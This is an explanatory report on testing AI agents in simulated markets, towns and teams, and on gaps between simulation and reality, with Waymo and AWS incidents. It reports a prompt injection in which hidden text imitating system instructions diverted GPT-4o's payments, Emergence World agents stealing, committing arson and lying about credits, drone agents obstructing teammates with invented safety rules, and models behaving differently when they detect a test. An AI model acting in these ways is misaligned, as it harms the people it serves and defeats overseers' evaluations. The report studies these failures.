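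Agents made worse choices when they saw longer lists of search results. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, some of which made the first offer.

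With every model, agents strongly favored the first offer. They accepted it 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The advantage was sometimes smaller, as when GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. These ratios don't measure how much better a late offer would have to be for agents to choose it. A team could measure that by making the late offer 10% cheaper, then 20%, then 50%. If agents rarely accept the late offer even at a large discount, businesses will gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

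Lack of skill explains most of these losses. Buyers and sellers want different prices, but an agent that accepts a poor first offer is failing its own customer. The clearest case is Qwen3-14B, a small open model that sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes kept making mistakes that its own output criticised. A team that looked only at its welfare score might have wrongly blamed the market's design.

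The researchers also tested a real conflict by having some businesses cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden text in their descriptions that imitated system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating business.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the market was static, so businesses could not learn from one sale to the next that replying quickly was worth more than offering a good price.

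### Real goods in four parallel markets

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents negotiated over people's real possessions. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them.

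Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic honoured the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, and told the employees which one only after they had answered a survey about all four. The agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

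Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. An Opus agent sold one employee's broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus earned $2.68 more per item on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

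The parallel design provides good evidence that the model caused the difference. Models were assigned to people at random, and each person's belongings, wishes and instructions were the same in every market, so a better bike or a more patient owner cannot explain the higher price. Running two mixed markets also made it less likely that a few lucky deals produced the result.

The evidence about negotiating style is weaker, because participants chose their own instructions. Some asked for an aggressive agent and others for a friendly one. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for those prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

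Buyers and sellers have conflicting interests over price, and the better negotiator gets a better price, mostly at the other side's expense. If the effects of a better buyer's agent and a better seller's agent are additive, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would change the price by only $0.23 (2.68 − 2.45). The experiment measured the advantage of having a better agent than one's neighbours, not the benefit of giving everyone a better agent.

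People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. However, participants judged Haiku's deals only on a survey and never exchanged goods on those terms, because the only market whose deals were honoured used Opus for everyone.

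The design also left out adversaries and outsiders. The participants were volunteers from one office who would meet in person to swap their things, and one asked to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive. Companies that profit from misleading other people's agents would have much stronger reasons than these volunteers to try the tricks in Microsoft's simulation.

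### A tourist boom that did not raise wages

A conflict can also develop slowly, as money moves between people who never negotiate directly. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of 100 agents in a town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses, for which they could set prices and wages. The software accounted for every rupee, so the researchers could follow the money tourists brought in.

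They compared two-week runs with few tourists and with many, using eight or nine runs of each.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses making sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

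Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. This could be the result of a conflict that the owners won, or the owners may never have considered raising wages. In a typical run of about 28,000 tool calls, agents used the price-setting tool only 18 times. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design made prices slow to change, and that they did not test a prompt reminding owners that they could raise wages. If adding that reminder raised wages, the fall could be explained without assuming that owners were protecting their profits. Another useful test would be a scripted owner that raises wages whenever demand rises, which would show whether the town's software lets the money reach workers at all.

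The agents also spent unusually little. Twenty agents chosen at random each received 5,000 rupees, and almost two weeks later they still held about 97% of the money. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. A simulated town whose agents save this much is poorly suited to studying booms and slumps, because extra income in one business rarely becomes extra demand in another.

To find what caused these results, Regmi and colleagues changed one feature at a time and compared runs with the same random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events. Assigning the agents to different places in the town had no detectable effect on wealth. Neither did removing their memory, although with only six pairs of runs a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Replacing the language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they compared, and each outcome moved in the same direction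 in all nine pairs. If the replacement had no effect, any one outcome would be that consistent about once in 256 tries (2 × 0.5⁹). Median wealth fell by 23%, and the failure rate of economic actions more than doubled. Findings about how agents run a simulated economy may therefore apply only to the model tested.

The length of the test also affected how much the agents' wealth ranking changed. After two weeks, the ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks, and 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks.

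### Crime in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, attracted more attention than the other experiments because its agents committed crimes. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools and could vote on new laws. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of those four models.

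| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

The Gemini count comes from Gizmodo and the Grok count from Fortune (2026), which reports that the Grok agents died out within four days. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs followed the same broad pattern, but they report only one run per town.

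The company's researchers told Live Science (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*) that the agents turned to crime because they had enough time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town does not fit this explanation, because five of its ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

Outside critics have questioned the design. Malwarebytes notes that the researchers forbade theft and violence but gave the agents tools for both. A newsletter post, also titled *Emergence World*, adds that the designers engineered the incentives and used only ten agents per town, and that the work had not yet been independently audited.

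The prompts, which Akkil and colleagues publish, make it a serious possibility that the agents were role-playing. Every agent is told that it can regain influence if it can "assert social dominance" by punching or intimidating others, but also that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool is described as an extreme crime, for use only if "your character" is driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and to see complacency as the enemy. In one of the first fights in the Grok town, this mediator shouted "punch the complacency out!" while hitting back.

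The prompts cannot fully explain the crimes, because the Claude agents had the same prompts and committed none. The models may differ in how readily they adopt such a role. Some of the thefts may also reflect a real conflict over credits, which the agents needed to stay alive. The researchers could separate these causes by rerunning the towns with neutral wording, and then with the original wording and free energy. If free energy stopped the thefts but not the punches, scarcity would explain only the thefts.

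Akkil and colleagues also conclude that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. However, the two figures cover different jobs. The Grok town's average includes the mediator and a resource strategist whose instructions suggest that it "destabilize rivals", while Gemini held both jobs in the mixed town. A fair comparison would give each job to the same model in both towns.

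A better example is Kade, a Claude agent with the same job in both towns. Kade broke no rules in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened that agent and stole from it twice. This is plausibly retaliation, but it is one agent's response in a single run.

A count of crimes also misses dishonesty. Agents in the Claude town told others that they had no credits left when the records showed that they had some. Auditors of the logs confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, partly because the town survived while agents elsewhere died and could no longer lie. The audit was necessary because the language model that first searched the logs often mistook true accusations for lies. Only 12 of the 28 messages it flagged in the mixed town were deceptive.

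### Changed orders and obstructive teammates

Agents can also work against each other because some have missed a change of plan. In one scenario from *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026), three agents are repairing a water network when their orders change to delivering bottled water instead. Only one agent receives the new orders at first, and its messages take one to three time steps to reach the others. An agent that continues the repairs may be ignoring the new orders or may not have received them. The paper's testbed, Strategic World, records when each agent receives the orders, acknowledges them and changes what it does, so researchers can tell the two cases apart.

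The researchers first checked that the tasks were possible. A scripted team that passed on the news immediately completed 35 of 36 test cases within 18 steps, and all 36 when given twice as many steps. A slower script completed 24 within 18 steps. Agents that failed at the shorter deadline could therefore simply have used their time inefficiently.

A small language model, Qwen3 4B, failed all three runs in which the orders changed and all three in which nothing changed. In separate checks, it could acknowledge an order, adopt it or pass it on when asked to do just one of these. When asked to do all three in sequence, it acknowledged the order three times instead. Its failures with changing orders are therefore not evidence of an inability to adapt or a coordination problem.

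Kim and colleagues next gave the model a task list and a shorter menu of actions, which was enough for it to pass the unchanging tasks. They then tested it with two scripted teammates in four new cases with changing orders. The model succeeded in one case with this help alone, in none when the prompt also included a general reminder to coordinate, and in all four when a rule made it notify both teammates before continuing its own work. Four cases are too few to estimate reliability, but since the reminder did not help, it is less likely that the rule helped merely by adding text to the prompt.

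Obstruction between teammates is harder to interpret. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness*, a 2026 conference abstract by Volkova, describes a simulated drone mission built on Concordia. Agents using the model Gemma-4 acted as pilot, navigator and photographer, each with its own objective. Some followed the agreed route but positioned themselves so that a teammate could not do its job, and sometimes cited nonexistent safety rules to justify this.

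Volkova attributes this to conflicts between the agents' objectives, but an agent that invents a safety rule may also have misremembered the real ones, which would be a lack of skill. The abstract does not report how often the obstruction occurred or whether a single agent with all three jobs would have avoided it. Its statistics are also hard to use because only 3 of 22 comparisons were tested for significance, and one reports that fuel level reduced a risk by 160.7%, which is impossible for an ordinary count or probability.

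### Finding the cause

Four controls help to separate a conflict of goals from a lack of skill and from role-play.

| Control | What to change | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted optimum | Replace the agents with a program designed to meet every goal | If it succeeds, the goals are attainable and the agents need a closer look |
| Single-agent baseline | Give one agent all the jobs and goals | If the same failure occurs, lack of skill is the likely cause |
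| Reworded prompts | Keep the facts, tools and goals, but remove dramatic language and personalities | If the behaviour stops, the wording was prompting it |
| Repeated seeds | Run every version many times from the same starting points | If the difference persists, chance is an unlikely explanation |

Suppose the pilot in a drone simulation blocks the photographer in 30 of 100 missions. A scripted crew completes the route and takes the photographs every time, so the mission is possible. One agent doing all three jobs spoils the photographs in only 5 missions, so the model can usually plan the flight. Neutral prompts reduce the number of obstructed missions only to 28, which could easily be chance. The team then makes the photographs part of the pilot's objective too, and the number falls to 6. Most of the obstruction therefore came from giving the agents separate objectives. If the neutral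 prompts had reduced the number to 6 instead, role-play would have been the better explanation.

A scripted program that fails is less informative than one that succeeds, because its author may have missed a solution. The single-agent baseline also removes the need to communicate, so if one agent succeeds where three fail, the testers still have to check whether messages went missing before attributing the failure to conflicting goals.

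Role-play can still cause harm after release. If the product's prompt describes the agent as a ruthless negotiator, it may behave like one with real customers. Rewording the prompt is an easy fix, but the agent may encounter similar language in a message from someone else's agent. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. None of the four controls rules this out, since the model could detect the test in every version.

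## Measuring how well a simulator matches reality

Scripted programs, single-agent baselines and reworded prompts can help explain why agents fail in a simulation, but they can't show whether the same agents would fail the same way after release. To find that out, a team has to measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how agents behave in simulation and how they behave in the world.

The gap between simulation and reality can cause two kinds of error. Systems that pass in simulation but fail in reality give the team false confidence, while systems that fail only in simulation raise false alarms. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. They recommend reporting how often each error occurs, because a stricter pass mark reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms.

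### Five kinds of validity

A test is valid if its results support the conclusions people draw from them. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe five kinds of validity that matter for groups of agents. The retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents can illustrate all five.

Content validity is how well the test covers the cases that matter. If the simulated retailer always has plenty of cash and its suppliers always deliver on time, the test leaves out the conditions in which the two agents are most likely to clash. Criterion validity is how well the result predicts a real outcome. The team could check whether the versions of the inventory agent that split the most orders in simulation also split the most in a pilot.

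Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what the team intends it to measure. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coordination score that counts messages expressing agreement. The inventory agent could agree to every spending limit and still place orders for $9,999, so it would score well while getting around the limit.

External validity is whether a finding from simulation holds in deployment. Agents that share a budget smoothly for ten simulated weeks with one supplier may not do so for a year with fifty suppliers. The effects of shortcuts such as short runs and tidy inputs can also compound.

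Consequential validity concerns what happens if the team acts on a wrong result. A missed conflict might leave a games shop short of consoles, so it loses some sales. The same mistake in a hospital's drug supply could harm patients, so the hospital would need stronger evidence before relying on the same simulator.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) suggests that losses of validity multiply. If 70% of the useful signal survives the choice of tasks, 80% survives the simulated customer and 75% survives the scoring, at most 42% is left. Caban calls the model a heuristic and could not quantify the loss from scoring for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The model is therefore a reason to be cautious about a final score, but it can't be used to correct the score.

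### Checking a simulator against real data

The team should choose what to compare based on the decision it has to make. If the retailer wants to know whether its agents will cause shortages, it should compare days out of stock, split orders and delivery times in the simulator with those in its real operations. Simulated emails need to read like real ones only if an agent acts on them.

A simulator that closely matches reality on one measure may not match it on another. More realistic camera images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can affect whether it brakes in time. Yet only 61 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues used measures from more than one of four groups: what the sensors detected, how the driving system behaved, how the vehicle moved and whether it was safe.

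Before tuning the simulator, the team should set aside some real data for testing. If it tunes the simulated delivery times to match January to June, it should test them against July to September, because agreement with the months used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy. The test data should also cover different conditions. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent the same steering commands to a small real car and its simulated copy. The copy's turning radius was 14% too small in right turns but 45% too small in left turns. They suggest that its calibration had probably relied on right turns.

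The team should then compare whole distributions as well as averages. Suppose 90% of real deliveries take 2 days and 10% take 12 days, while every simulated delivery takes 3 days. Both average 3 days. If the inventory agent keeps 5 days of stock, the simulated shop never runs out, but the real one runs out while waiting for one delivery in ten. The K-S distance, used earlier to compare network apps, is 0.9 here, close to its maximum of 1.

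A simulation can also reach the same end result as a real test but differ in how events unfold over time. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated car with a real one as each turns to face the opposite way. The simulated car turned in a short burst that peaked at 208 degrees per second, while the real car turned more evenly and peaked at 40. Comparing the two sets of data also exposed a defect in the simulator that neither set revealed alone.

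Some parameters will remain uncertain, and the team should vary them. For instance, it may not know whether the finance chief will take an hour or three days to approve an order. If the agents clash only when approval takes more than a day, finding out the real approval time is more useful than thousands of extra runs. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance but don't correct a wrong assumption, so 10,000 runs with one-hour approvals could give a precise but badly wrong answer. As long as a plausible value would turn a pass into a fail, the team should treat the result as undecided.

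The team should state the conditions under which it trusts the simulator. For the retailer, these might be 20 to 60 orders a day, deliveries within two weeks, and the exact models and prompts tested. The team would have to justify relying on a simulated Christmas rush of 300 orders a day, which is outside those limits, as UN guidelines on automated vehicles also recommend. After changing a model, a prompt or the simulator, the team should again compare simulated and real results for anything the change could affect.

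### Why accurate agents can make an inaccurate group

Suppose a team makes simulated copies of two ordering agents and checks each copy against recorded stock levels. Each copy orders 48% of any shortage, close to the real agent's 52%. Both agents read a stock record that is one round old, so, as in the earlier stock example, the swings fade only if the agents together order less than 100% of the shortage. The copies order 96%, so the simulated stock slowly settles, but the real agents order 104%, so the real swings grow. The check missed this because recorded stock levels do not change in response to the copies' orders.

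Errors can also coincide more often in reality than in simulation, even when each agent's error rate is the same in both. Suppose two agents check invoices, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones in simulation and in reality. If the simulated agents make their mistakes independently, both will miss 1% of the faulty invoices. If the real agents share a language model, they may tend to miss the same invoices, and the figure could be as high as 10%.

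The team therefore has to compare the agents' joint behaviour in the simulator and in reality, such as how often both fail at once, how quickly one responds to the other and whether a disturbance grows or fades. But agents that have never worked together outside a testbed have no real-world records of joint behaviour. Records from an earlier version of the group or a few runs with the real software and equipment can help. Without either, the first direct comparison has to wait for the pilot.

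Adding detail to the simulation does not reliably solve this problem. Reid and colleagues warn that as a simulation grows more complex, it can look more like real companies in general but become harder to calibrate to any particular one.

### The same scenarios in simulation and on a track

Researchers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same scenarios in simulation and with a real vehicle. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used simulation to choose test cases for a self-driving car on a track. The car behaved unsafely in five of the eight track runs (62.5%) that repeated simulated failures. It stayed safe in 93.3% of the runs that repeated cases it had handled safely in simulation.

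This result can help a team decide what to try on the track, since scenarios that failed in simulation were much more likely to cause trouble there than scenarios that succeeded. But eight independent runs are too few to give a reliable recurrence rate. Five of them failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91%.

The 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues is less encouraging. They drove their small car round indoor tracks with obstacles, using either a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed or a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. Besides fully simulated and fully real runs, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car responded to simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they added virtual objects to the real car's sensor data.

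The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Software and setting | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

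In the other three combinations of software and setting, nothing failed in any type of test. Across all six combinations, 5 of 29 runs failed in full simulation (17%) and 7 of 29 failed in reality (24%). None of the simulated failures recurred in reality, and the simulation missed all seven real ones, even though the overall failure rates were fairly similar.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The real failures therefore came from poor obstacle detection, which did not show up in simulation because the simulated sensor was too accurate. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, likewise say that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

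Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every combination. That is promising for teams that cannot safely put real obstacles in front of a car, but the evidence comes from one small vehicle tested indoors, with only three to eight runs per case.

Repeating a failing scenario in other simulators is a check that takes fewer resources. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes failures peculiar to one simulator, but it doesn't help with failures that every simulator misses. For example, the modular system would have passed in three simulators if all of them had overly accurate sensors.

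### Simulated customers

Language models that stand in for people need the same kind of comparison. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or flight bookings for a customer played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The agent used GPT-5.2 throughout.

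The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier. They tended to provide all the details at once and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role.

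The simulators also gave overly positive feedback. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic score predicted satisfaction no better. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations marked as failures under this score.

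The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent on 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company that changed its simulator between two releases could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in its agent.

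Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people to attempt 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The simulated average was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which seems close.

Within the levels, the differences were much larger. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The average size of the gap, weighted by the number of conversations at each level, was 15.1 percentage points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five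 times in a row 33% of the time (0.8⁵). That explanation fits the 60% level less well, since the agent did worse there with people than in simulation.

A single simulated success rate also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The smaller differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

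Simulated customers may even lead a team to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Human customers misunderstood the task or followed only part of it more often than simulated customers did. A team that saw only the simulated conversations would probably work on the agent's accuracy, although its real customers needed an agent that could cope with confusion.

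Newer models and better prompts have not reliably made simulations of people more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with published studies of people. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger ones were not consistently better.

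Half of Li and colleagues' 30 tests concern relationships between answers, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing data. This is useful because a simulated population can give the right average answer to every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. The behaviour scores are harder to trust because the published formula gives higher scores to larger effects, whether or not real people show them. A simulation in which the tested change has no effect scores 50, and a score above 95 requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other.

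Overly cooperative simulated customers are a particular problem in tests for conflict. A simulated shopper who waits for a late delivery makes the conflict between the inventory and cash-flow agents look minor. A real shopper might cancel, or order the same item from three shops and return two, which would change the demand that both agents respond to.

Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for fast, broad comparisons. They recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each type of work and includes both easy and hard cases, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order as they did in the simulator. A team that uses human conversations to improve its simulator should set others aside to test it. The study's participants were mostly English speakers in the United States playing a role, so a company with other customers would need its own comparison.

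### Safety factors

Some gap will remain however carefully a team validates its simulator. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for it with a safety factor n, by which the team multiplies the failure rate p that it observed in simulation:

estimated failure rate after release = p × n

For example, if agents mishandle 0.2% of simulated orders and the team chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for 1%. In 10,000 orders, that means preparing for 100 failures instead of 20. Reid and colleagues recommend smaller factors for well-validated simulations of constrained settings and larger ones for complex models of the real world.

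The rule at least discourages a team from presenting the simulated rate as a forecast. But the factor is a judgement, and another engineer could choose 2 or 20 from the same evidence. Past releases can provide a firmer basis. If the real failure rates of three earlier versions were 1.5, 2 and 4 times the simulated rates, a factor of 5 would be fairly cautious for a similar version. It would have little support for a version that added a third agent, which could interact with the others in ways the earlier comparisons didn't cover.

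Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a correction factor cannot account for failures that the simulator cannot produce. The modular driving system failed in none of its eight simulated runs but in half of its real ones, and any multiple of zero is zero. Using the rule of three's upper bound instead would not solve the problem, since a factor of 5 would raise the 0.1% bound for 3,000 runs without a failure only to 0.5%.

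A team can deal with such failures better by listing what the simulator leaves out, such as sensor errors, impatient customers or mistakes that agents share because they use the same model. It can then ask whether each missing feature could bring the agents' objectives into conflict. If one could, the team needs to test it in a different testbed or watch for it closely in the pilot.

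## Why systems have behaved differently once deployed

Listing what a simulator leaves out helps only if someone thinks of the omissions that matter. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, have both explained publicly how sensible rules in their systems caused problems through interactions the companies had not planned for. Language-model agents may also recognise a test and behave differently in it than they would after release.

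### The honking car park

In the summer of 2024, Waymo began parking its taxis beside a block of flats in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reported that neighbours heard the empty cars honking at one another at all hours, often loudly enough to wake them.

Waymo programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. Chris Bonelli, a Waymo spokesperson quoted in The Verge's *Self-driving cars*, said that the feature worked well in the city but that the company "didn't quite anticipate" how often the cars would honk in its own car parks.

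On a street, the reversing car usually has a driver who hears the horn and stops, but in the car park the reversing car was usually another Waymo. Heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions among the parked vehicles. Even if only one manoeuvre in ten sets off a horn, 40 cars that each make six manoeuvres a night will produce 24 honks for the neighbours to hear. A test of one car would probably count each of those honks as a success, because the car had warned of a possible collision.

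Waymo updated the software to quieten the cars, but the honking, which began on 28 July, continued after at least two updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

A simulation of a few dozen identical cars sharing one car park overnight would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had counted the honks. Some Melting Pot tests use a similar setup, filling a game with copies of a single agent. Noise is easy to overlook when a feature is meant to prevent collisions.

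### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars were stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. It may also ask the company's remote support to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait for a reply, which added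 to the congestion.

Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a backlog can form suddenly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They keep up if 9 arrive each minute, but if 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to answer. In this example, a smaller power cut that produced 9 requests a minute would have given little warning of the backlog.

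Faster answers might not have been enough. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, some of the taxis were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo temporarily stopped the service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it may not help when a different event makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

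The company could have found the backlog beforehand by simulating the whole fleet during a city-wide power cut, with a realistic number of staff answering requests. The engineers would then have increased the number of traffic lights without power until staff could no longer clear the queue. A test with one car and an immediate reply from staff would have shown only that the car could cross the junction.

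### The race between two address programs

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region because its record in the domain name system (DNS), where programs look up its numerical addresses, had become empty. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that maintained the record. One program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new plan of which equipment should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that the service did not depend on any one copy. Each Enactor checked before it started that its plan was newer than the last one applied. When it finished, it deleted plans that were much older than its own. Both rules make sense for a single Enactor, but together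 they allowed the following sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was new, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began deleting old plans. At the same moment, the first applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, replacing the newer one. It did not repeat its check, which was now out of date.
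4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan because it was many versions behind. That plan was now the one in use, so the deletion removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the record in about two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted almost twelve more hours because the recovery overloaded other systems.

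The program that managed AWS's physical servers had to renew a temporary claim, or lease, on each one. So many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out and went back into the queue. The program made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program. Later, automated health checks began to fail on healthy equipment because new servers did not yet have complete network connections. The system repeatedly removed equipment from service and put it back, which added to the load on the health checks.

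AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before switching them back on. It is also limiting how much capacity the health checks can remove and building tests of the recovery process for server leases.

To test for the race, engineers would pause one Enactor just after its check, let another apply a much newer plan and begin deleting old ones, and then let the first continue. Running both at normal speed would rarely produce that order of events. To find the later failures, engineers would need a different test that cuts off the database for a few hours at realistic scale and then reconnects it.

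### How foreseeable these failures were

All of these scenarios were harder to foresee than they look in hindsight. Waymo's checks had worked well in smaller power cuts, and few people designing a collision warning would think of a car park at night. The AWS engineers faced an enormous number of possible sequences. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test finds the problem only if it runs one of the few that cause damage.

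A team can improve its chances of finding a failure without predicting exactly what it will be. It can fill a site with copies of one system, make every agent need the same helper at once, or pause a program after each check it makes. These tests can expose assumptions that fail under pressure, such as the one in the 2010 flash crash that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers.

### Blackmail in tests and in "reality"

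Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

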